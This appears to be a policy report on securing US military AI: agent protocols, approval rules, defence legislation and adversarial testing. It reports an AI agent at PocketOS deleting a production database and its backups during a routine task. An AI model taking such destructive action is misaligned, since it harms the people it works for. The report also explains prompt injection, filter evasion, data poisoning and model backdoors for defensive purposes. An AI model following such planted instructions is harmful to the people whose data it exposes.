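| Message integrity | No built-in check that a message is unaltered | Products that add no signatures keep this weakness |
| Input checks | Strict checking is left to developers | Some pass unchecked input to programs that execute it |
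| Separation | No means of isolating services from one another | Developers may reuse a server built for harmless data on sensitive data |
| Logging | Only basic guidance | Many keep minimal logs or none |

These tokens are mostly bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A thief who copies one can pose as the legitimate client until the token expires or the server cancels it.

The clearest implementation fault in the sheet is a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers under development. The program accepted unverified input, which allowed an attacker to run commands on the computer. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1. The MCP server for GitHub, a service for storing code, obtained blanket access to a user's public and private projects, so a malicious tool could copy a private project's contents into a public one. Permission to read private code and permission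 to publish code are each reasonable, but an agent with both can leak private code. This case is less clearly an implementation fault, because the server's developers could have asked for narrower access but the protocol did not require them to.

A general standard like MCP arguably has to leave choices to developers, since a public weather service, for example, does not need a login. The NSA accepts that this flexibility is part of MCP's appeal, but observes that developers often leave out protections that are optional. It also compares MCP to early web protocols, which had similarly loose designs.

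The sheet refers to the protocol's specification of 25 November 2025, and later versions may fix some of the weaknesses. None of its examples involves a military system, and several are demonstrations by researchers. The examples show that the weaknesses are real, but not how often hostile states exploit them.

### The NSA centre's recommendations

The NSA advises giving each server access only to the files and networks it needs, and explicitly denying the rest. It also advises organisations to group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that a public weather tool never shares a zone with personnel records. The NSA gives no detailed advice on issuing or cancelling tokens, although it lists poor token management among the main weaknesses. The April guide partly fills this gap with advice on short-lived credentials and repeated checks.

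On message integrity, the NSA recommends adding digital signatures to sensitive messages. MCP normally relies on an encrypted connection, which protects a message between two computers but does not prove to a later recipient that nobody changed it on the way. A developer could sign each message together with an expiry time and a number used only once:

s = Sign(k, m ‖ t ‖ n)

Here m is the message, t its expiry time, n the number, k the sender's secret key, and ‖ means the items are joined. The signature exposes any change to the message, as it does for a model file. If an intruder resends an old message unchanged, the recipient finds that it has expired or that its number has appeared before. But in the tent example the clerk's own agent sends the query to the personnel database, so the query's signature would be valid.

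Validation means checking every request against a fixed format, an expected range of values and the task it is supposed to serve. The NSA gives the example of an agent that does mathematics. An attacker could send it a valid equation but alter another field so that the agent also reads or writes files. A check on the equation alone would miss this. The personnel query would also have a valid format, and only a check against the clerk's task would show that it was out of place.

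The NSA recommends isolating each tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the tool can reach. It also recommends keeping private data on a local server where possible and using a filtering proxy, a program that checks outgoing traffic, to allow connections only to approved addresses. The NSA tells organisations to treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next, even if they have vetted the tool that produced it. Some proxies can check MCP messages for planted instructions, but the NSA calls them limited and immature.

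Logs should record every use of a tool, including the exact request, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result to reveal later changes. The NSA also recommends keeping an inventory of MCP servers and scanning the network for unauthorised ones. Scanning is particularly useful because developers can quickly set up servers that the security team doesn't know about and so can't protect.

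### Why permissions matter when filters fail

Neither publication reports how often any defence stops prompt injection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners write that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. They also warn that tests of agent security may give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. A defence's high success rate against a fixed list of known attacks would therefore be weak evidence that it could stop an attacker who can keep rewording a prompt until it works.

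Even a very good filter would have trouble with a persistent attacker. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a filter blocks 99 per cent of planted instructions and that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is about 63 per cent for 100 attempts and over 99 per cent for 500. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches a sentence once will normally catch an exact copy. An attacker would therefore vary the wording, and could learn from any visible failures. The owner of an agent that reads thousands of outside documents a week should probably assume that some hostile text will get past the filter.

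Permissions then determine how much harm the text can do. If the clerk's agent can read only the quotations and email only the three companies, the planted line cannot make it reveal the guards' phone numbers. The agent might still send one company another company's prices, so the clerk should also limit which quotation it can use in each email.

Narrow permissions also limit accidents. An agent at the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's production database and its backups, though nobody had attacked it. In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the company's head blames blanket permission for the deletion.

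At the October conference, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet said "you can't expect the model to protect itself" and recommended putting controls outside it. Fortinet has an interest in selling such controls, but his argument does not depend on that interest. A database can apply a fixed rule about who may read a record, whereas the model has to interpret language that an enemy may have written.

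Permissions do not stop an AI agent from giving a false answer. For an intelligence analyst, a false summary may be worse than an attempted data theft, and catching it requires checking it against other sources.

### Agents on GenAI.mil and classified networks

The department already gives agents to a very large number of people. GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial models, opened with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data. That clearance concerns the kind of data the service may hold and does not measure how well the models resist planted instructions.

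The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* invites all three million of the department's personnel to build custom agents on the portal without writing code. These agents can carry out several steps, take in data from various sources, and be shared with a team "for immediate deployment". Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the portal had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents by July 2026. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, later put the number of agents at more than half a million.

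Many of these agents may be simple assistants that draft reports for someone to read, and would be less dangerous than agents that can change records. Even so, their number makes the April guide hard to follow. If one security officer spent ten minutes reviewing each of 500,000 agents, the reviews would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 42 years of full-time work. The department would need to enforce most limits automatically, for example by preventing any home-made agent from sending email outside the department or searching personnel records.

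Outside text can reach the portal's models. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that Gemini on GenAI.mil originally checked its answers against stored Google search results, and that some users worried this could corrupt its output. An enemy could plant instructions on a web page that Google might then store. The department does not control how Google trains Gemini, so it must rely mainly on limiting the model's data and tools. The NSA sheet directly covers only tools that use MCP, but its advice on permissions and validation suits any similar connection.

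In May 2026 the department signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to deploy AI on classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. These networks are harder to reach from outside, but intelligence agencies put foreign text on them in the form of intercepted messages and captured files. An agent on these networks may also be able to combine secrets from many sources. The NSA's advice to keep sensitive data on local servers and separate it by classification fits this case well.

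The department plans to use agents for much more than low-risk tasks. Its Agent Network project uses them to speed up "battle management, decision support, and targeting", with the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners (Department of War). The department says the project produces options for commanders, so people may still make the decisions. But a planted instruction could influence a decision by causing an agent to remove an option or make one look better, even if the agent cannot fire a weapon.

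Parts of the Army follow the agencies' advice more closely. Army Cyber Command has trained agents in a sandbox and treats them like new human operators with limited duties. People check the agents' work, and the command plans to loosen the restrictions gradually, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. Its commander said in October that none had strayed, but that is the command's own assessment. Through a separate effort, Project Griffin, the Army is seeking agents to defend its networks. The requirements include an automatic audit trail, a master switch to shut the agents down and an undo function, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). An undo function can restore a firewall setting but cannot retrieve data that has already left the network.

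### Rules for agents

The department does not appear to have published a binding rule specifically for AI agents. Its AI strategy of January 2026 ordered a playbook for designing and deploying agents quickly and securely, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The AI office's website describes the playbook as a work in progress (Department of War). Internal or classified rules may exist, and the general security rules for department systems still apply.

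A narrower Pentagon instruction on software development took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function critical for safety or security. Developers may enter non-public information only into approved AI services on the department's own systems (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). The instruction covers an agent that writes software for the department, but not one that only answers suppliers' emails.

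Section 703 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further for intelligence data. It contains rules for AI systems that both choose and carry out actions, as well as a system for tracking incidents. The rules would not cover systems that only advise a human operator, such as many of the assistants on GenAI.mil.

The bill would give the director of national intelligence one year to review how agents identify themselves and gain access to intelligence. The review would have to cover whether investigators can trace an agent's actions to the cleared person it was acting for. The government has no unified identity system for non-human users, though the intelligence community's chief information officer is developing an identity service and planning trials (Breaking Defense, 2026).

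Until the review was complete, the director could not let any "external department or agency" use intelligence in an agent. The ban could delay military projects that depend on intelligence, possibly including Agent Network. But the provision does not specify how it would apply to the defence department, which contains several intelligence agencies and ordinary military units. The ban covers only outside users, so an intelligence agency could apparently keep running its own agents during the review.

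After the review, the director would have to issue policy on agents and consider controls for it such as logging each action and its inputs, reversing unauthorised actions, and requiring outside users to document which other systems an agent can reach. The director would also consider criteria for choosing connection standards, with a preference for open ones that several model providers support and that receive continuing independent security review. The bill does not name MCP. It requires the director only to "consider" these controls, so the final policy could omit some of them even if Congress passed section 703 unchanged.

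## Department rules for approving and buying AI systems

The NSA's advice on training data and agents is not binding on Army units, but a unit may not run an AI system on a department network until a designated official has granted an authorisation to operate. In December 2025 Congress ordered the department to add further requirements, including some for the companies that supply its AI.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), whose second version is dated 14 July 2025, consists mostly of suggested safeguards. The people responsible for a system decide which ones are appropriate and feasible. Every department system, with or without AI, still needs an authorisation, and a project that leaves out a suggested safeguard has to record the omission so that the official who signs it can judge the risk.

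### The steps to an authorisation

The process comes from DoD Instruction 8510.01, which the AI office's website lists as the policy establishing the department's Risk Management Framework (Department of War). The process would apply, for example, if the Army wanted to run the vehicle detector on a server that receives drone footage.

The team first categorises the system by identifying what information the detector handles and how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, rating each as low, moderate or high. Footage of an empty road might rate low for confidentiality, but integrity would rate high if commanders relied on the detector to warn them of tanks. The rating can change, because a model that combines many harmless reports may produce a sensitive one. The department therefore recommends reviewing a system's outputs at least every time an official renews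 its authorisation.

The team uses the ratings to select a baseline set of controls, which are specified safeguards such as limiting accounts, keeping logs or encrypting stored data. It then adds or drops controls to suit the system. The system can also inherit controls from the server it runs on, so if the server's owner already encrypts the disks, the detector's engineers don't have to.

Assessors then check whether the controls work, and staff scan the software for known flaws. If a scan finds a serious flaw, administrators fix it and the engineers retest the detector, because changing the server can affect how the model runs.

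The authorising official reads the evidence and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The official can refuse, or can approve a system with an unrepaired flaw if the team records the flaw in a plan with tasks and dates for fixing it. A system that skipped steps or lacks evidence can receive only a conditional authorisation. Each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk, so two commands could properly reach different decisions about the same detector.

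After approval, the team must keep scanning and patching the system and must review its controls at least once a year. The department also wants staff to look for behaviour that departs from the model's training, junk data meant to sway its output, and floods of queries meant to make monitoring too expensive. An official may sometimes accept the risk of not monitoring a system, but must justify that decision in writing.

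### Two parts, one signature

The Department of Defense divides an AI system into the model and the "infrastructure layer", the computers, storage and network that host it. Only the infrastructure needs an authorisation. The model goes through a shorter procedure called Assess Only, and the results go into the infrastructure's file. They include the model's source, its training background, scan results, security tests and, where applicable, a software bill of materials.

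Adding a new model to an approved server doesn't usually require a new authorisation, although the authorising official can demand one and should if the risk has changed. This is practical because engineers may retrain a detector many times a year, but it means that the model, which is the part an enemy is most likely to deceive, goes through the lighter procedure.

The biggest change in the guide's second version was a list of controls for assessing models. The guide takes its threats from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the research organisation MITRE. It lists 23 threats to systems in use, including evasion, model extraction, model inversion and junk data. For all 23, it gives one general paragraph recommending configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring, followed by a long table of standard controls.

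Nearly all of these requirements are ordinary computer security, so they have the same limits as the NSA's advice on deployment. A detector can meet them and still miss a tank under a patterned tarpaulin. The scanner checks the software against catalogues of known flaws, but those catalogues don't list a backdoor or a weakness to a particular pattern that the model acquired in training.

The controls for systems under development include penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, and a team could extend this testing to attacks on the model. The department also says that testers need to try AI in realistic, contested conditions, and it requires the team to include the model's test results in the file.

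Deciding who has to act on those results is harder. The Department of Defense writes that authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", though performance figures should inform their decisions. The guide sets no performance standard and refers readers to the AI office's toolkit on responsible AI. If the detector missed a tank, the security assessor and the people who measure accuracy could therefore each treat the miss as the other's responsibility. The department also concedes that it cannot say in general how much security evidence is enough. An official could refuse to sign without proof that the detector can withstand attack, but the guide does not require officials to ask for that proof.

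The department has made the guide's advice binding for one use, writing proprietary software with AI. The chief information officer signed the instruction on AI-assisted software development on 31 August 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Under the instruction, developers writing proprietary software may use only AI services that were built to the guide's security requirements and have formal approval, MeriTalk reports. The supplier must also guarantee by contract that it won't use government data or prompts to train models for others, and must let officials audit how developers use the service.

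This rule is based on a guide that lets system owners choose among its controls, so a supplier could leave out half of them, with reasons, and still plausibly claim to have followed the guide. The rule also covers only tools for writing software, so it does not apply to the vehicle detector.

### The new risk-management construct

On 24 September 2025, two months after revising the guide, the Department of War (2025) announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The department said the old framework's reliance on static checklists and manual work had left systems vulnerable and slowed the delivery of secure ones.

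The construct has five phases. Engineers design security into a system, build it, and stress-test it before it becomes fully operational. When it goes into service, they connect it to automatic monitoring, and operators watch for threats on live dashboards. The main change the Department of War wants is to replace "snapshot in time" assessments with continuous ones, so that a system keeps its authorisation as long as the monitoring shows acceptable risk.

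Several of the construct's ten principles were already in the tailoring guide, including inherited controls, continuous authorisation, and reciprocity, under which one office accepts another's assessment. But when the department revised the guide, it was still working out what an AI system would have to do to earn continuous authorisation. The announcement of the construct doesn't mention AI. The chief information officer's online library still listed the tailoring guide in July 2026 (Department of War), so the construct apparently did not replace it.

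Continuous monitoring would improve the vehicle detector's protection against some attacks. It could reveal within minutes that someone had swapped the model file or that the server was sending data to an unfamiliar address, while a yearly review might take months. It wouldn't reveal the tarpaulin, which doesn't affect the server. The construct also calls for testing based on known threats, and officials could use that provision to require test attacks on the model.

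Reciprocity also works better for servers than for models. Disk encryption works the same way in Arizona and Alaska, but a detector tested in the desert may do badly in snow, where an enemy may also use different camouflage. The Department of Defense asks officials to check that the existing evidence fits the new use before accepting it. That check takes time and some knowledge of AI, and a busy official could easily skip it.

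### What Congress required in the 2026 act

Most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has come through the annual defence act, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, many meant to speed up adoption. Five directly affect how the department approves, buys and secures AI.

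| Section | Subject | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Security policy for all department AI | Secretary of defence | Policy by 16 June 2026; report by 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Security requirements for purchased AI | Secretary, then contractors | None for the requirements; progress update by 16 June 2026 |
| 1515 | AI in compulsory cybersecurity training | Chief information officer | 18 December 2026 |
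| 1521 | Time limits for authorising cloud services | Authorising officials | Applies to each authorisation |
| 1532 | Ban on DeepSeek and related AI | Secretary and contractors | 17 January 2026 |

The broadest rule, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires a single security policy for all the department's AI. It lists seven threats: hostile code in saved model files, tampering with models, data leaks, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks. The policy must cover a system's whole life and include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

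The list of seven threats in section 1512 doesn't name evasion. The word "including" before the list lets the secretary add other threats, and the policy must also protect systems against "unauthorized manipulation", which could reasonably cover evasion with a tarpaulin. Still, a policy that dealt only with the seven named threats would do little for a drone operator. The list doesn't name data poisoning either. The Congressional Research Service mentions data poisoning in its summary of section 1512, but the term appears in section 1513. Section 1512 covers poisoning only through its general references to supply-chain attacks and corruption.

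The report due to the two armed services committees on 31 August had to assess the department's current practice, identify gaps, and examine the risk from AI software that staff use with or without permission. Congress did not require the department to publish the report or the policy, so outsiders may not be able to check them.

Section 1513 may be more powerful because it applies to companies. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the secretary to write a framework of cyber and physical security standards and then require contractors to follow it, by changing the department's procurement rules or by similar means. It covers any contractor that develops, deploys, stores or hosts an AI system the department has acquired. For the vehicle detector, that would include the company that trained it and the cloud provider that runs it. The protected parts include the weights,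 the source code, the training data and the software used to evaluate the model.

The framework must address insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering and theft. It should build on existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which the department uses to check its contractors' security. It gives priority to the most capable AI systems, and its strictest requirements must protect them about as well as national security systems are protected. The framework could partly fill the gap in the NSA director's authority over contractors, since a contract can require a company to inspect its training images.

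Congress set a deadline for the progress update but not for the framework. It also told the secretary to weigh the security benefit against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and to tailor the rules narrowly to what each contractor does. A secretary who puts speed first could use those clauses to justify light requirements. Until the department changes its procurement rules or takes some similar step, section 1513 puts no direct duty on contractors.

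The department's recent rules on political bias in AI show what such a step might look like. In October 2026 it issued standard contract terms requiring language model suppliers to comply with Trump's order on "unbiased AI", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. A supplier has 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, and the department treats the terms as material, which gives it grounds to act if the supplier doesn't fix the problem. Security terms could similarly require a supplier to explain within 15 days why a detector missed a tank, which would be more useful than a general promise to follow good practice.

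*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which is one sentence long, requires the mandatory cybersecurity course for service members and civilian employees to cover security problems specific to AI. A supply clerk might learn, for example, that a supplier's quotation can contain hidden instructions to an AI agent. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a senior official described plans to make AI a "fundamental requirement" in training cybersecurity staff. These staff are a much smaller group than the one section 1515 covers, but they probably need the training most.

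Section 1521 addresses delay by setting mandatory timelines for officials who authorise "cloud-hosted platforms, services, and applications", according to the Congressional Research Service, which does not give the timelines' length. The idea was in the House's version of the bill in July 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’26 Defense Policy Bill Takes Aim at Speed*. The timelines would cover a chatbot that staff reach through a cloud service but apparently not a detector installed on a drone, so the quickest approvals may go to the language models that read the most outside text.

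The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* bans the department from using AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, and gave the department 30 days to remove this AI from its systems. The ban also covers AI from any business that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 per cent. Contractors may not use the banned AI on defence contracts, though the section doesn't stop them from using it for other customers. The secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, certain military operations and critical functions.

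Section 1532 only requires the secretary to "consider" guidance against other companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, under those countries' control or on certain US government lists. Unless the secretary had issued such guidance, a contractor could use another Chinese company's model without breaking the section. Summaries often make the ban sound wider than it is. The Congressional Research Service, for example, describes it as also covering AI from those four countries.

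A ban by origin is easy to apply when the supplier is known, because an official can check the supplier's name without testing the system. It is less clear whether the ban covers an American company's product built on DeepSeek's freely available weights. The ban applies to AI "developed by" DeepSeek and its successors, and lawyers could argue about how much retraining it takes before a model no longer counts as DeepSeek's. Origin is also a poor indicator of poisoning, since section 1532 would allow an American detector trained on pictures from a hijacked web address.

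### Speed and security

In its AI strategy of January 2026, the department promised an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", and in a national security memorandum in June, Trump pressed the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster too. Officials who approve systems are therefore under strong pressure to do so quickly.

That pressure has a serious military justification. A unit that waits a year for a vehicle detector spends the year searching footage by eye, and human analysts also miss tanks. Much of the delay has also added little security. In 2024, contractors had to prove to one official after another that the same product was safe, as Breaking Defense's *House subcommittee pushes for reciprocity guidance for cloud computing in draft NDAA* (2024) describes.

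Slow approval can make a system easier to deceive. Suppose an enemy changes the pattern on its tarpaulins every four weeks to fool a detector, and engineers notice each new pattern at once and take a week to retrain the detector. If approval takes eight weeks, the new version arrives nine weeks after the pattern appeared, and the enemy has already changed it twice. If approval takes one week, the detector works against the current pattern for about half of each cycle. In practice, engineers would take longer to notice a new pattern, which would make a long approval even more harmful.

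The opposing case is that officials may not have time for the difficult tests. Specialists need days or weeks to search for a backdoor or attack a detector with new patterns, while a supplier's assurances take minutes to read. An official facing a deadline may therefore approve the system with conditions and leave those tests for later. Once a unit depends on the system, switching it off weakens the unit, so the tests may be delayed further. Other offices that accept the first approval under reciprocity can then repeat the official's mistake.

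Which side is right depends largely on how officials spend the waiting time. If a detector waits eight weeks while people check the server's encryption for the third time, the department can cut most of that wait without losing any protection against deception. But a shorter process removes the step most likely to find a weakness if testers spend those weeks attacking the model. The repeated checks on cloud products suggest that the department could cut a good deal of duplicate work. However, a rule that only shortens the total time gives officials no reason to keep the attack testing, which is slower and needs scarcer skills.

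The best recent audit evidence covers a related subject, whether AI projects follow the department's six principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and performance for Congress, reported on this on 14 October 2026. It surveyed officials from 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and six had identified risks in using their system in operations.

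Officials from three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in service. That is worrying because the department's security rules also require monitoring, although the officials may have been thinking of the model's performance rather than its server's security. Some projects were also at an early stage, which makes not knowing more forgivable. Ten projects are too few to represent three hundred, and the survey did not measure whether any system could resist an attack.

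The review also found that projects followed the principles unevenly. Alissa Czyz, who directed it, pointed out that the principles are in a memo and "not a department instruction", although the department had signalled that projects should follow them. The NSA's guidance and most of the tailoring guide have a similar status, so projects may follow them just as unevenly.

Officials told the GAO that they needed more expert help. The division that helps teach the principles had permission to hire 10 people in 2023, but only three of the posts were filled in February 2026, or about one person for every hundred projects. The GAO found that the department was unlikely to fill the remaining posts.

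## Testing and red-teaming of military AI

Testers usually judge a vehicle detector by running it on footage that was not used to train it and counting its mistakes. A security test adds an attacker, who paints vehicles, queries the model or tampers with its data to make it fail. The score then depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the detector, so testers need to report what the attacker knew about the model and how long they tried. Testers also need to report how much a failure would harm the mission.

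### Accuracy, attack and risk

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI, defines three measures. For a tank detector, accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct, recall is the share of real tanks it finds, and precision is the share of its "tank" labels that are right. Accuracy can be misleading when tanks are rare. If one frame in a hundred shows a tank, a detector that never reports one is 99 per cent accurate.

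An attack can sharply lower one measure of a detector's performance without changing another. Suppose a detector finds 95 of 100 tanks and raises five false alarms, so recall and precision are both 95 per cent. The enemy then puts out inflatable decoys, and the detector labels 380 of them as tanks. Recall is still 95 per cent, but precision falls to about 20 per cent, and analysts spend most of their time looking at decoys.

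Even the right measure does not give the risk. Suppose detector A finds 95 per cent of tanks in ordinary footage but only 60 per cent of those under a patterned tarpaulin. If the enemy covers a fraction p of its tanks, the share that the detector finds is

0.95(1 − p) + 0.60p = 0.95 − 0.35p

Engineers could retrain the detector to get better at finding tanks under tarpaulins, but this might reduce its accuracy on ordinary footage. Suppose the retrained version, detector B, finds 90 per cent of uncovered tanks and 80 per cent of covered ones.

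| Share of tanks the enemy covers | Found by detector A | Found by detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| 20% | 88% | 88% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 85% |
| 100% | 60% | 80% |

Detector A scores higher on clean footage, and Detector B scores higher under attack. A is the better choice only if the enemy covers fewer than 20 per cent of its tanks, so a buyer who compared only one set of scores could choose the wrong detector.

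The better choice also depends on how much harm each mistake does. An enemy would probably save its tarpaulins for the tanks it most wants to hide. If missing one of those does five times as much harm as missing an ordinary tank, B becomes the better choice once the enemy covers about 5 per cent of its tanks.

Nobody on the American side knows p, and the enemy can change it at will. An enemy that discovers its tarpaulins work will make more of them, so a weak detector also makes attacks more likely. Records of past attacks don't help much in estimating p, because a successful evasion may leave no trace. But to choose between A and B, a buyer only needs to judge whether p is likely to be above or below the value at which they perform equally well.

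The 60 per cent figure also applies to only one attack. A better-informed attacker might do more damage, as happened in RAND's classifier test, and a detector that still works well after 100 queries may do much worse after 10,000. A useful report would give results for several levels of attacker knowledge and effort. It would also state whether the testers printed their pattern or pasted it into the image file, because RAND's patches worked far better when pasted.

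How much a model's errors harm a mission depends on the people and sensors around it. If a detector finds 60 per cent of covered tanks and analysts with radar find half of the rest, the team finds 80 per cent. If the analysts trust the detector so much that they stop looking, the figure stays at 60 per cent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correspond directly to operational performance.

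### Operational tests

The Department of Defense tests new systems in stages. Developmental tests help engineers find faults while they are still building a system. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published by the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, gives advice on these tests. Operational tests check whether military users can do their jobs with the system in realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the people who build weapons, issued the manual on operational tests of AI in December 2024.

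The manual also covers live-fire testing, which checks whether a system survives enemy attack, including cyber and electronic attack. It requires these tests for AI to include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation (querying the system for information), evasion and extraction. This requirement goes further than the department's tailoring guide for security approvals, which does not require officials to ask for proof that a detector can withstand attack.

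However, the requirement is loosely worded. The statutory definition of counter-AI already covers interrogation and most extraction. The manual's glossary defines extraction as retrieving information from data "using AI techniques", which fits an ordinary use of AI better than it fits stealing a model. The manual also sets no minimum for the number of attacks or the attackers' knowledge, and no pass mark, so a programme that tried a few weak attacks could plausibly claim to have complied.

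Under the rules on test data, developers and testers share one set of test images so that both can measure the model in the same way. The testers must also keep an independent set that the developers never see. This set has no images in common with the others, includes unfamiliar conditions, and may include erroneous inputs. Keeping it separate stops a company from tuning its detector to the images used in the independent test. Testing on this set would not reveal a backdoor unless the testers happened to include the trigger.

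Testers also have to allow for changes in the model itself. Training involves chance, so engineers who train a detector twice on the same images may get two slightly different models. Engineers may also compress a model to fit on a drone, which can change its answers, so the department tells testers to consider these effects. Programme managers must plan which changes after release will trigger new tests.

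Programme managers must give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications. Test organisations should also help write contracts that give them access to the model's weights ("trained parameters" in the manual). Testers can then use the weights to calculate the most damaging changes to an image, and can search the training data for mislabelled images, such as yellow triangles labelled "truck".

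The manual's biggest gap is its scope. The 2024 version excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and "other advanced types" until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers the vehicle detector but not the language models on GenAI.mil, although prompt injection makes those models easier for an outsider to attack. The exclusion was understandable when testers had no settled methods, but the department has since given such models to more than a million people.

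### The AI office's test tools

The department's AI office funds the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of compatible software tools for testing AI models, mainly those that interpret images. MITRE's *Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) Test and Evaluation Tools* says JATIC aims to help people understand more deeply how models perform. Without shared tools, each programme would have to write its own test software or rely on the vendor's.

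Several of the tools appear in *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of slides that the AI office issued when it was still called the CDAO. Terminus divides a collection of images into training, validation and test sets without favouring any subgroup. RealLabel uses a model's answers to find images that people probably mislabelled. Gradient turns test results into PowerPoint slides. Organisations without their own test computers can install RAVEN, a ready-made platform that runs in a commercial cloud or on local machines.

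RealLabel could help catch a dishonest subcontractor who labels tanks as trucks, because a detector trained on correctly labeled images would produce predictions that differ from the false labels. But if the detector has already trained on the mislabeled pictures with yellow triangles, it may also classify those tanks as trucks, leaving RealLabel no mismatch to flag.

The software company Kitware built two more of the tools, XAITK and NRTK, and released both as open source. XAITK can draw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. On a poisoned picture, the map would probably highlight the triangle, but a tester would first need such a picture. NRTK tests natural robustness, which is how well a model handles changes that aren't designed to fool it, such as blur. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, the company was exploring ways to use saliency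 maps to explain failures in NRTK's tests.

A good result on tests of natural robustness is weak evidence of security, because random changes do far less damage than ones an attacker has chosen. Testers need to test against both common natural conditions, such as fog, and deliberate obstructions, such as tarpaulins.

Kitware received a one-year, $2.2 million award for a second phase of the work. The Department of War still listed JATIC among its testing resources online in July 2026, which suggests that the AI office still recommends the tools. The listing doesn't show how many programmes use the tools or whether the tools have kept a weak model out of service.

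### Two hundred people and three medical chatbots

In its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming pilot, the AI office had more than 200 likely users look for faults in three popular language models, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, which reprints the department's announcement. The participants included clinicians and health analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit, ran the exercise.

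Participants tested the models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. Clinicians are well suited to this work because they can notice when a fluent summary omits a drug allergy, which a computer security specialist might miss. They are probably less good at inventing the hostile instructions a foreign intelligence service might plant in a patient's file.

The exercise produced more than 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases". MeriTalk's *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities* omits the word "potential", which makes the result sound more certain than it was. The total also combines security problems with biased answers, which can occur without an attacker. The findings average about four per participant, but calculating a failure rate would require the number of attempts. Finding 800 problems in 2,000 conversations would be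 much more worrying than finding 800 in 200,000.

The test data may be the most lasting product. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that the AI office planned to turn the results into datasets for evaluating future models. A hospital could rerun the same questions whenever a vendor changed its model. The datasets would lose much of their value if vendors trained their models on the questions.

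An earlier exercise, in spring 2024, offered participants a financial bounty. The department announced the medical pilot's results in January 2025, after the pilot had ended. The AI office's spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) that the work complemented the office's efforts to speed up the adoption of generative AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the department to run its own regular tests instead of relying on vendor-led or occasional ones, and to test models with attacks before deploying them.

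### Break AI and Counter AI

The Army announced two efforts called Break AI and Counter AI in August 2024. Breaking Defense's *Break and counter* (2024) describes the second as defending against an enemy's use of AI. The name is misleading, because Congress used the same words four months later for attacks on AI systems. Defending against an enemy drone that used AI to find American tanks would fall under the Army's Counter AI, while an enemy's use of a tarpaulin to fool an American AI system would be counter-AI under the statute.

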